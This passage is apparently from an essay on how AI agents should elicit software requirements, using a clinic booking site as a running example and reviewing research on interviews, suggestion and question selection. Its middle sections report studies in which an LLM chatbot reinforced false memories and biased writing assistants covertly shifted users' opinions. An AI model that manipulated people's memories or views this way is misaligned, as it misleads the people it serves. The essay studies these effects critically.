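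In *card sorting*, the analyst writes each type of appointment on a card and asks a receptionist to arrange the cards in piles. The receptionist puts vaccinations and blood tests together and first consultations elsewhere. When the analyst asks what separates the piles, the receptionist explains that a nurse can do everything in the first pile. In *thinking aloud*, also called protocol analysis, the receptionist talks while doing the job. During a call, the receptionist could murmur something that an interview might never have brought up, such as that the patient sounds short of breath and can't wait until next week.

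### What the reviews found

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) presented the first results of a systematic review, which uses a fixed procedure to search for all the studies on a question. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) gave a fuller account of the same work. The search found 564 publications, and the reviewers used 26 of them. These contained 30 studies, which tested 43 techniques and produced 100 separate results. For *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2008), Dieste, Lopez and Ramos obtained some of the publications that the original team could not, and added 13 studies and more than 60 results. The three publications therefore do not independently confirm one another. The original search stopped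 in March 2005, and many of the studies concern expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, rather than ordinary software.

Reviewers usually combine experiments by meta-analysis, which averages the size of an effect across studies. It requires at least two replications of the same experiment, each reporting its means, variances and number of participants. Few of these studies qualified, because researchers had changed the task or the type of participant between experiments, and some had not published even the means. The reviewers instead used a method close to vote counting. They replaced the names of techniques and measures with codes, so that whoever combined the results could not favour a technique, and then checked whether similar experiments found effects in the same direction.

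Dieste and colleagues had to judge which studies were similar enough to group together. They treated a study comparing interviews with laddering as making the same comparison as one of "free elicitation" and "hierarchical dichotomization". Free elicitation is a marketing researcher's name for an interview, and hierarchical dichotomization is very like laddering, except that every branch of the tree splits in two. Grouping the studies is reasonable, but counting each study as one vote shows only the direction of a difference, not its size, and gives a very small experiment as much weight as a large one.

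Interviews, preferably structured, came out best overall. Laddering was almost as good, while card sorting and thinking aloud drew out less. Davis and colleagues also reported that an analyst's experience did not appear to matter, and that making intermediate representations during the session had no significant benefit. They called all of this preliminary because most of the studies had never been replicated. The support for individual findings in the 2008 update was indeed thin:

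| Finding | Studies in favour | Studies that found no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Laddering gathers fuller information than sorting | 2 | 1 |
| Open interviews are more efficient than scaling (rating or comparing items) | 2 | 0 |
| Laddering is harder to apply than open interviews | 2 | 0 |
| Scaling is harder to apply than open interviews | 2 | 0 |

The same four researchers ran all three studies that compared laddering with sorting. The other three findings are based on the same two papers about the attributes people see in products, one in *Marketing Letters* and one in *Wood and Fiber Science*. The update also overturned an earlier finding that open interviews and laddering take equally long. With the new studies included, one experiment found that open interviews take longer, one found that laddering does, and two found no difference.

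Textbooks often advise analysts to choose a technique to suit the situation. That advice is hard to test against this evidence, because Carrizo Moreno, in *Empirical evidence of the influence of contextual attributes*, found that almost half of the circumstances said to affect how well a technique works had not been studied empirically.

### Structure and prompts

The advantage of structured interviews has somewhat better support, because several experiments tested it directly. In *Knowledge Acquisition Using Structured Interviewing* (Agarwal and Tanniru, 1990), 20 graduate students and 10 experienced practitioners interviewed senior managers to extract the rules and criteria the managers used to allocate money and other resources. Some interviewers held open interviews, and others asked questions derived from a general model of how managers make decisions.

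In open interviews, the experienced practitioners extracted about 9% more than the students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But students who used the structured interview did significantly better than both the other students and the practitioners. On this task, the list of questions made up for the students' lack of experience. Agarwal and Tanniru had no complete list of the managers' rules, so they could count the rules each interviewer found but not the ones each missed.

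Marakas and Elam (1998), in *Semantic Structuring in Analyst Acquisition and Representation of Facts in Requirements Analysis*, obtained a similar result with 20 participants, a mix of final-year master's students and professional analysts and developers. Participants did better with a semi-structured "semantic" interview than with an open one. With either type of interview, the professionals identified only about 3% more requirements than the students. A difference at least this large would be common even if experience had no effect (p = 0.75). Marakas and Elam concluded that disciplined questioning is "not necessarily learned from practice" and that training can improve it.

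These experiments show that some structure is better than none, but they don't show which questions to put on the list. Browne and Rogich (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation*, compared three sets of prompts for an online grocery shop, with 45 participants who had some experience of computers and databases. One set used the reporter's questions: who, what, when, where, how and why. Another was based on a theory of how people organise knowledge. The third, which Browne and Rogich had designed from their own model of elicitation, drew out the most requirements, and the reporter's questions drew out the fewest. The better prompts produced more detail but not wider coverage, since the three sets did not differ significantly in how many categories of requirement they reached.

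Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) suggest in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* that the reporter's questions did worst because they were too abstract. A person asked "Who uses the system?" has little to work with, while a person asked "What would your customers want the system to do?" is prompted to picture particular people with particular wants. Aranda and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pitts and Browne that supports this, in which 54 professional analysts conducted an open interview and then a second one with prompts. Analysts whose prompts were specific questions, designed to counter known weaknesses in human thinking, gathered more requirements than those with general prompts. In this experiment, the specific prompts increased both the number of categories and the detail within them.

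Other prompts help interviewees remember. In *A Theoretically Grounded Approach to Assist Memory Recall During Information Requirements Determination*, Moody, Blanton and Cheney tried the cognitive interview, which psychologists developed to help witnesses remember events. In an experiment with reference librarians as interviewees, it was more effective and more efficient than the standard interview.

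Each of these results comes from a particular laboratory task. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López reviewed the weaknesses reported in five interview experiments, including those by Agarwal and Tanniru, Marakas and Elam, and Browne and Rogich. These included role play instead of real clients, convenience samples, a single subject area and, for Pitts and Browne, a single interviewee. Pitts and Browne also scored requirements against categories they had fixed in advance. Prompts based on the same idea of a requirement as the scoring scheme may score higher for that reason. Even so, the experiments found effects in the same direction with different prompts and different kinds of interviewee.

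### Who asks and who answers

The experiments with structured interviews also suggest that experience contributes little, but they were too small to be conclusive. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2023) reports 12 quasi-experiments with 124 participants. They are quasi-experiments because researchers can't assign experience to participants. The total appears to count 14 people twice, since they interviewed about both subjects. Most participants were master's students in Madrid, though many had worked in industry, and 21 were attending a requirements conference.

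Each participant questioned a researcher who played the client, usually for 30 minutes, and then had up to 90 minutes to write a report. The client described either a battery-recycling plant, which was unfamiliar to almost everyone, or a messaging system, which was familiar. Aranda and colleagues had listed every concept, process and requirement in advance, 51 for recycling and 54 for messaging, and a participant's score was the percentage that appeared in the report. They then estimated how many percentage points each additional year of experience was worth:

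| Type of experience | Battery recycling | Messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Conducting interviews | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| Requirements work | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Developing software | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Any work in industry | −0.5 | −2.6 |

None of these estimates is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For battery recycling, the four types of experience together explained 2% of the variation in scores. For messaging they explained 21%, and two estimates came close to significance: the gain from interviewing (p = 0.08) and the loss from general work experience (p = 0.077). But only 29 people had complete data for messaging, and only one participant there reported five or more years of interviewing. The estimate of 4.4 points a year is therefore weak evidence about people with many years of interviewing experience. The 2023 study is better evidence that experience doesn't help much with an unfamiliar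 subject than that it helps with a familiar one.

The task may also have given experienced analysts little chance to use what they know. The client answered whatever the analyst asked and had no conflicting interests, and nobody had to negotiate. For this reason, Aranda and colleagues limit their conclusions to strict question-and-answer interviews.

Knowledge of the subject is a different matter from years in the profession. In Aranda, Dieste and Juristo's *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, 14 master's students each conducted one interview about messaging and one about battery recycling. Three months later, after a requirements course, 13 of them interviewed the same two researchers about university enrolment and stock trading. An analysis of both rounds together estimated the effect of each factor on the score:

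| Factor | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which researcher played the client | 26.7 | 15.3 to 38.2 |
| Before or after the course | 20.9 | 14.3 to 27.5 |
| Familiar or unfamiliar subject | 7.3 | 2.6 to 12.0 |
| Second or first interview of a round | 7.3 | −0.4 to 15.1 |

The person who answered mattered more than anything the analyst brought to the interview. In the first round, students recovered about a quarter of the list from one researcher and half from the other. Both researchers had studied the same list and were told to answer fully but volunteer nothing beyond the question. The researcher from whom students recovered half spoke Spanish, his first language, and the other spoke English, his second, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the person from that of the language. The 2023 study used data from more interviews and put the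 difference between interviewees at 18 to 23 points, but it could not separate person and language either.

The effect of training is uncertain too. There was no comparison group that skipped the course, the topics changed between the rounds, and the students had already done the exercise once. The lecturer was also one of the two interviewees. Aranda and colleagues (2023) estimated the gain from six weeks of a similar course at about 5 points, a quarter of the earlier estimate. A gain between the two estimates seems plausible, and it fits Marakas and Elam's conclusion that questioning can be taught.

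Familiarity with the subject helped, but less than most textbooks assume. Students who knew the subject finished in about 24 minutes on average, compared with 30 for the others, perhaps because they filled gaps from their own knowledge instead of asking. Hadar and colleagues found that domain knowledge can make some analysts overconfident. Niknafs and Berry reported from an experiment with 19 teams that brainstorming teams produced more ideas when they included someone ignorant of the subject, but the effect was no longer significant when they enlarged the experiment to 40 teams. Ignorance may be more useful for inventing ideas than for finding out what a particular client already knows.

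### What analysts notice and what they write down

Two analysts who each score 50% may have found the same half of the list or, between them, all of it. In their 2024 study, Aranda and colleagues therefore used the reports from the same series of interviews to examine which items analysts found.

The analysts tended to find the same things. Nearly all the items that most of them noticed were close to the battery or the sorting machine in one case, and to the user or the message in the other, which were the central parts of each subject. In the recycling exercise, most analysts found 47% of the concepts and processes and most missed 44%, with the rest too close to call. More experienced analysts missed much the same things. Aranda and colleagues hypothesize that people start from the central object and work outwards through whatever is connected to it, rarely jumping to a part of the subject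 with no obvious link. This would explain why prompts help, since a prompt can raise a topic that would not otherwise have come up. At the clinic, an analyst who starts from "patient" and "appointment" will probably reach cancellations and reminders, but may never reach the insurer who has to approve certain treatments.

Part of the loss happened after the interview. In two further exercises, a total of 24 master's students listened to a recording that described everything on the list. They could stop and replay it for 20 minutes. They wrote a report and then completed a questionnaire about the subject.

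| Subject | Interview, then report | Recording, then report | Recording, then questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 35% | 35% | 71% |
| Battery recycling | 42% | 56% | 67% |

For messaging, the participants had heard every item but left almost two thirds of them out of their reports. They could supply most of the items when the questionnaire asked about them. Aranda and colleagues conclude that the omissions come mainly from the report, not the conversation. The messaging figures support this better than the recycling figures, where hearing the full description raised the report score from 42% to 56%, so the interviews had evidently missed something. A questionnaire also hints at what belongs in the answer, and some participants may have guessed. But even a generous allowance for guessing would leave a large gap between the messaging reports and the questionnaire answers.

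### What an agent can copy

The experiments support giving an agent a fixed set of question types to work through, instead of leaving it to follow the conversation. Novices gained from such a list without needing years of practice. An agent that knows a great deal about clinics in general and nothing about this one is in a somewhat similar position. For the booking site, the list might look like this:

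| Type of question | At the clinic | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Go through each part of a general model of the subject | "Who books, who changes a booking, who cancels, who pays?" | Agarwal and Tanniru |
| Ask what particular people would want | "What would a new patient want the site to do?" | Browne and Rogich |
| Ask why, then how else | "Why reminders? How else could you fill empty slots?" | The reviews, for laddering |
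| Jump to something unconnected | "Does anyone outside the clinic have to approve a visit?" | Indirect: the gaps that Aranda and colleagues found |

A question on a general list can also uncover a goal that the agent had not considered. In the earlier example, the site was for referring doctors with probability 0.30, and the open question revealed this only if the manager thought of them. Suppose the manager forgets them half the time and names a group of patients instead. If the right design is worth 100 and a wrong one 20, the expected worth before any deduction for asking is 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 88. The agent can add the prompt "Does anyone book on a patient's behalf?" without having thought of referring doctors. This recovers the missing 12, with a deduction of 5 for asking. If the manager forgets with probability *f*, the prompt recovers 24*f*, so it is worth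 asking whenever *f* is above about 0.21.

An agent can also copy the questionnaire. After the conversation, it could search the transcript for an answer to each item on its list, instead of writing a free summary, and then ask about the items with no answer. The improvement may be smaller than the one Aranda and colleagues measured, because people left things out of their reports partly due to limits of memory and time, which affect an agent less. But the check takes none of the manager's time. The agent should choose whom to ask with similar care. If one interviewee can provide twice as much information as another, an agent may learn more from talking to a receptionist, in the receptionist's own language, than from asking the manager better questions.

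The numbers from the Madrid experiments should not carry over to AI systems. Most participants were students in a single short interview, and a language model may gain less from a list because it can already produce dozens of questions unprompted. A busy manager might also abandon a long list halfway, whereas the researchers who played clients had agreed to sit through it. These researchers had memorised a written description, so they could put into words everything the analysts were looking for. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about skills that are hard to put into words, such as the receptionist's ability to hear urgency.

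The scoring also gave every item equal weight, whether or not it would have changed the design. In the experiment on domain knowledge, Aranda and colleagues left goals out of the count, partly because every participant identified them. The scores measure how much detail people gathered about a system whose purpose was already clear. At the clinic, the agent's worst possible mistake is to misunderstand the purpose, and it could find most of the details on such a list and still build the site for the wrong people.

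## How the questioner changes the answer

The researchers who played clients in Madrid had memorised their answers, so a student could miss an item but could hardly change it. A clinic manager remembers part of the answer and works out the rest during the conversation, and the questioner can influence both.

### Planted answers

People who hear something false about an event often report it later in place of what they saw, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. Appan and Browne (2012), in *The Impact of Analyst-Induced Misinformation on the Requirements Elicitation Process*, tested whether analysts can cause it. Users answered questions about facts and beliefs from their own experience after receiving false information. The misinformation made their requirements less accurate, more so in interviews than in surveys.

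An experiment with a chatbot suggests why interviews might be worse. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Some people answered in a survey and some answered a chatbot that read from a script. The rest had a chatbot that ran on a language model, with instructions to agree with each answer and reinforce it. The figures are shares of the five false details that people took for real memories:

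| Group | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat format alone probably did little harm. The agreeing chatbot also reacted to answers: when someone wrongly confirmed that there was a camera, it praised their attention to detail and added that the footage had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. Human interviewers, unlike forms, also react to answers, which may be why Appan and Browne found interviews more vulnerable. After a week, false memories had nearly doubled in the first group, which had been asked no misleading questions. The agreeing chatbot's group therefore went from having more than three times as many false memories as the first group to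 having less than twice as many.

A clinic manager describing their own wishes, rather than a stranger's crime, is only partly protected from suggestion. Hellenthal, Howe and Knott (2016), in *It Must Be My Favorite Brand*, had 50 people fill a basket with brands they had chosen themselves, and photographed them with it. A week later, the participants saw a doctored photograph in which less-liked competitors had replaced some of those brands. A memory test then showed a robust misinformation effect.

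An accurate question can also do harm, because recalling some things makes related things harder to recall, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. In *Investigating Retrieval-Induced Forgetting*, Appan and Browne (2010) found this effect in requirements work over both short and longer periods, and they suggest it as one reason requirements are missed. If the agent spends ten minutes asking about cancellations, the manager may find it harder to think of the other reasons people call.

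### An echoed answer at the clinic

Suppose the agent opens with "I take it the site is mainly for new patients?" Managers who want that say yes. Of those who want a site for existing patients, half correct the agent and the other half repeat its suggestion. As before, the probability is 0.6 that the manager wants a site for new patients and 0.4 that they want one for existing patients. The right design is still worth 100 and the wrong one 20.

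The agent hears "new" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. That answer is right only 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75% of the time, while the answer "existing" is always right. If the agent builds whatever the manager names, it builds the right site with probability 0.8 and averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. An agent that assumes the manager's answer is always right expects 100.

If a share *e* of the managers who want the other site repeat the suggestion, the result is 100 − 32*e*. When all of them do, the result is 68, the same as the agent would get by building without asking. If asking subtracts 5 from the result, it is worthwhile only while *e* is below about 0.84.

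Unlike random errors, echoes all favour what the agent already believed. Over many projects, managers would confirm the agent's opening guess 80% of the time, although it is right only 60% of the time. An agent that learned from its own records would therefore conclude that it was good at guessing, and might reasonably start to ask fewer questions.

### Questions that seem too obvious to ask

An analyst who feels sure of the answer may not ask the question. In *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012) studied 69 final-year information systems students from two successive classes, who practised interviewing one another and then interviewed real customers. They collected 239 remarks about how knowing the customer's field had affected, or would have affected, the interviews. Only 17 were negative, and students who knew the field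 made 15 of those. Four of the negative remarks concerned questions that had seemed too trivial to ask. One student reflected that by not asking, "I have basically decided the answer for the customer".

Five analysts with 8 to 16 years of experience took the problem more seriously. All five agreed that knowing a field can lock an analyst into one point of view, and four agreed that analysts lose information by skipping questions that seem trivial. One admitted to interrupting customers and said that "although I thought I knew what he meant, I actually didn't". Another gave a commercial reason, that a consultancy gets paid fastest by duplicating its previous project. The analyst who disagreed argued that customers would bring up anything important, but the art historian never mentioned that his photo libraries were on paper.

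These are opinions about interviews, and Hadar and colleagues did not count the requirements that each analyst missed. They did find that, with real customers, students who knew the field asked an average of 4.7 questions specific to it per interview, compared with 1.0 for the others. Knowledge therefore helped them ask about details, but it may also lead analysts to skip basic questions that seem unnecessary.

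A language model trained on a lot of text about clinics could easily make this mistake. Suppose its training data included so many booking sites for new patients that it gives that goal a probability of 0.95, when the correct figure is 0.6. By its estimate, building at once yields 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96 on average, so a perfect answer would add only 4, less than the 5 that asking subtracts. It therefore builds without asking and gets 68 on average, when a perfect answer would have added 32.

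### Answers that protect the person

The clinic's receptionists may know better than anyone which calls a website could take over, but they may also fear for their jobs. In a laboratory study for the doctoral dissertation *Respondent Perceived Threat During the Information Systems Requirements Determination Process*, Castillo (2017) tested whether such fear affects people's answers. Participants who felt threatened by a planned system gave worse answers, and the whole effect was statistically explained by how well they thought they could adapt to the change. This suggests that a receptionist who expects to cope with the new system would answer about as well as one with nothing to fear. The effect could well be larger at work, since a laboratory can only imitate the prospect of losing a job.

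A motive is harder to correct for than an echo. If a receptionist says that most calls are too complicated for a website, this may be self-protection, but it may also be true, since some callers do need a person who can hear that they are unwell. Rewording the question will not help much when the receptionist knows which answer is safer. The agent would do better to look at a source with nothing to lose, such as the clinic's telephone log, or to tell the receptionists truthfully what the site will mean for their work. (In a group, people may also agree with one another against their own view.)

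### Calling a wish a requirement

The questioner can also distort an answer while writing it down. Suppose the manager says that text-message reminders might be nice. If the questioner writes "The site shall send reminders by text message" in the specification, whoever designs the site can't tell that it was a passing thought.

Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019), in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, measured what such wording does to designers. They listed 25 features for a health and fitness app and gave participants an hour to sketch a design. Some received the features as ideas ("The system might measure calorie intake") and others as requirements ("The system shall measure calorie intake"). The first experiment had 42 postgraduates in England. The second had 34 in Finland and compared ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority. Two judges, who did not know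 which list a designer had received, scored each design from 1 to 5:

| Experiment | Wording of the list | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| England | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Finland | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Finland | Prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and they are large for a change of a few words. Each country had different judges, so the scores are comparable only within each experiment. Mohanani and colleagues suspected that the word "requirement" leads designers to treat a list as settled and stop questioning it. Participants who received requirements did rate the list as a more important guide to their design. But those ratings statistically accounted for only part of the gain in practicality and almost none of the loss in originality, so the cause of that loss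 is still unclear. In *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021) studied 42 designers in 21 pairs and again concluded that the framing inhibits creativity.

A clinic probably wants a practical booking site more than an original one, so calling the listed items "requirements" could even help when the list is right. It does harm when an item is doubtful, because the word discourages the designer from checking it. Mohanani and colleagues recommend recording how important each item is and how much evidence supports it, and keeping the word "requirement" for items that score high on both. An agent could easily do this. For example, it could note that the manager mentioned reminders once, in passing, and mark the need for them as undecided for whoever works on the site next, including itself in a later session.

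### Menus and drafts from AI systems

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers developers an agent toolkit that presents clarifying questions to users as multiple-choice options, according to its documentation. The options save typing, but they also show users the agent's ideas before the users have said anything.

A list of options can limit an answer without making it false. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined how people write with an assistant that proposes opinionated text as they go. The writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing among the ideas the assistant presented. The earlier question that offered only new or existing patients limits the answer in the same way.

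Suggestions can also change what people say they believe. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. When an assistant's autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of an issue, the attitudes people reported afterwards moved towards that side. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, although warnings often protect people against misinformation. People may also fail to notice an agent's slant. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated agents with hidden aims about as highly as neutral ones for how personal, sound and informative they were.

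Reading a summary back to the stakeholder caught some of Ferrari's misunderstandings, but this check is weaker if people approve text that misrepresents them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judge the writers from the text. AI help made the writers seem more opinionated, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. The study covered political opinions rather than software requirements, but a manager might likewise approve a well-written summary that is firmer than anything they said.

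Answering questions can also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people each use an AI assistant for three everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions per task, each with two options. Everyone then received a plan for each task, and two of the three plans broke a rule in the task description. For example, a plan might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but have it delivered in two weeks, when the task allowed only one.

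| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty plans whose error the person pointed out | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Part of the extra acceptance was justified, because the assistant fitted its plans to the preferences people had given, while those who were not asked got a preference picked at random and had more reason to want changes. But a plan that suits someone's taste should still follow the rules, and people who had answered questions were particularly likely to miss errors on the subjects of those questions. They accepted 60% of plans with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was on a subject the assistant had not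 asked about, and they pointed out the error 23% of the time instead of 37%.

A manager who has echoed "new patients" may therefore look less closely at that part of the finished site than one the agent never asked. None of these experiments measured whether an agent's menu changes which goal a person names, so the clinic example's echo rate of one half is an assumption.

### Wording, order and follow-up questions

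The simplest remedy is neutral wording. "Who is the site for?" doesn't suggest an answer to the manager. The agent should also keep its reaction neutral, because the agreeing chatbot did much worse than the scripted one. Research on interviewing children also supports open wording. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 78 children aged six to eight watched a video and then answered questions from ChatGPT or an untrained adult. With either interviewer, the question types that guidelines recommend, mainly open questions, drew out more correct information than the types they discourage, such as yes-or-no questions. Adults are probably less suggestible than young children, so the benefit for a clinic manager may be smaller.

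The evidence on putting open questions first is mixed. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, mock witnesses who gave an early account to a chatbot or a person recalled more, and more accurately, a week later than those who had not. But *Retrieval Enhances Eyewitness Suggestibility to Misinformation in Free and Cued Recall* starts from the finding that people who have just recalled an event can become more susceptible to false information that follows. Asking an open question first therefore does not make later suggestions safe, but it gives the agent a record of what the manager said before hearing any suggestions, which it can compare with later answers.

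Asking again helps only if the second question avoids the first one's bias. Suppose the half of managers who echo would echo any group the agent named. After hearing "new", the agent could repeat the question with the opposite suggestion, existing patients, or it could ask neutrally and get a truthful answer. With 5 subtracted for each question it asks, the strategies compare as follows:

| Agent's strategy | True expected worth |
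|---|---|
| Build for new patients at once | 68 |
| Suggest new patients, then build what the manager says | 79 |
| Suggest new patients; if the manager agrees, suggest existing patients | 75 |
| Suggest new patients; if the manager agrees, ask neutrally | 91 |
| Ask neutrally from the start | 95 |

Suggesting the opposite exposes the managers who echo, because they contradict themselves, but it does not reveal what they want. The agent's belief in new patients returns to 0.6, and it builds the same site as before after asking more questions. The neutral follow-up does reveal what they want, although 91 is a best case. Chan and colleagues found that false memories induced by the agreeing chatbot persisted after a week, so a suggestion could still affect the answer to a later neutral question.

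The agent can also follow up by offering a choice instead of asking a question in words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared describing one's preferences to an AI agent in a written prompt with letting the agent infer them from one's choices. As few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as their written prompts did. People often picked the less accurate method, so the agent should not simply ask managers how they would like to be questioned. At the clinic, it could show them one sketch that opens with registration and another that opens with rebooking, and ask which, if either, is closer to what they want.

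The agent can also include the echo in its answer model. It would still build the same thing after a single answer, but it would have a reason to ask again. After hearing "new", it would assign new patients a probability of 0.75 instead of 1, and calculate that a truthful answer to a second question would add 20 to its expected result. An agent that ignores echoes would expect no gain from asking again. The agent doesn't need to know the true echo rate. With these numbers, the neutral follow-up is worth asking for any agent that assumes a rate above one in ten.

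## Choosing the most useful question

A neutral question can still waste the manager's time. The agent could ask who the site is for, what colour it should be or which software holds the patient records, so it needs a way to rank these questions. Researchers mostly use either value of information, which measures the expected improvement in the result, or information gain, which measures only the reduction in uncertainty. The two often produce similar rankings, but where they differ, an agent that uses information gain can ask questions whose answers make no difference to the site.

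### Two ways to score a question

As before, let *b*(θ) be the agent's probability for each goal θ. Let U(*d*, θ) be the worth of design *d* if the goal is θ. An agent that stops asking picks the design with the highest expected worth, so its expected result is:

V(*b*) = the highest value, over all designs *d*, of the sum of *b*(θ) × U(*d*, θ) over all goals θ

After an answer *a*, the agent has a new belief *b*ₐ and can choose again. The value of information is the improvement it expects:

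value of information = the sum of P(*a*) × V(*b*ₐ) over all answers *a*, minus V(*b*)

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduce this figure by a penalty for asking the question. Their agent asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero.

Information gain uses entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and 1 when it is evenly divided between two goals:

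H(*b*) = −(the sum of *b*(θ) × log₂ *b*(θ) over all goals θ)

information gain = H(*b*) minus the sum of P(*a*) × H(*b*ₐ) over all answers *a*

At the clinic, the agent gives probability 0.6 to a site for new patients and 0.4 to one for existing patients, so the entropy of its belief is 0.97 bits. Suppose the manager answers correctly 80% of the time. The manager says "new patients" with probability 0.56, which raises the agent's belief in that goal to about 0.86, and "existing patients" with probability 0.44, which raises its belief in that goal to about 0.73. Either way, the agent builds the site the manager named. This is the right site 80% of the time, so the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, compared with 68 for building at once. The value of information is therefore 16, or 11 after subtracting 5 for asking. The information gain is about 0.27 bits.

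Now suppose the question is so confusing that the manager answers correctly only 55% of the time. Hearing "existing patients" raises the agent's belief in that goal from 0.4 to just 0.45, so it still builds for new patients. The question yields about 0.007 bits of information, but because no answer changes the design, it is worth nothing, even before counting the effort of asking.

| How often the manager is right | Value of information | Information gain |
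|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0 | 0.007 bits |
| 60% | 0 | 0.03 bits |
| 80% | 16 | 0.27 bits |
| 90% | 24 | 0.51 bits |
| 100% | 32 | 0.97 bits |

The value of asking the manager stays at zero until the manager is right more than 60% of the time, because the agent already gives its best guess a 60% probability. Information gain is above zero as soon as the manager does better than a coin toss.

The two measures can also rank questions differently. Suppose the agent has no idea whether the manager would prefer a green site or a blue one, and the wrong colour lowers the site's value by 1. A reliable answer about the colour yields a full bit of information, slightly more than a reliable answer about the patients. But it is worth only 0.5, because an agent that guessed would be wrong half the time and lose 1 each time it was. An agent that ranked its questions by information gain would therefore ask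 about the colour first, even though the answer about the patients is worth 32.

Information gain does not account for the stakes. If the wrong site were worth 98 instead of 20, an answer with 80% accuracy would still yield 0.27 bits, but its value would fall from 16 to 0.4. Dong and colleagues varied the stakes in their tests, making the right animal name worth 1 and the right disease diagnosis worth 10. Across four kinds of task, their agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But none of those alternatives ranked questions by information gain, so the result does not settle which measure is better.

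*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison and treats asking as an assistance game. Its assistant, REVOIR, handles ambiguous factual questions. A language model lists five things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It proposes five clarifying questions, simulates how a user who meant each one of those things would answer, and estimates how good its reply would then be. The researchers also ran a version that scored questions by information gain.

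With the small model Llama-3.1-8B and the highest limits on message length, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average and scored 0.553 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The information-gain version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and another that asked until its uncertainty was low enough came close to REVOIR in correctness, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Calculating the value of information reduced the number of questions more than it improved the answers, at least with the simulated users in these tests.

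Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that the value of information becomes information gain when the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an agent that only has to know what the manager wants, but the clinic's agent also has to build something.

Still, an agent can use information gain without knowing what each design is worth. REVOIR, by contrast, relies on a language model's estimates of how good its replies would be, and poor estimates could lead to poor questions. Putting numbers on outcomes is even harder for moral choices. Information gain also suits an agent that will use what it learns in many later decisions it cannot yet list, as a household robot might.

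### Questions that are easy to answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, an influential early study of household robots by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), a robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. The robot assumes that the person's goal is a set of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and that a movement's reward is the weighted sum of its features.

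A popular method at the time chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. Suppose a person's preferred speed for a robot reaching for a plate could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The method would have the robot ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, because a correct answer would eliminate half the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question offering two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method. The method had worked in practice because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck on a different one first.

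They replaced the score with information gain, which they wrote in a second, equivalent form:

information gain = H(answer) minus the average of H(answer | θ) over all goals θ

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's goal, which is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person finds easy. The robot proceeds as follows:

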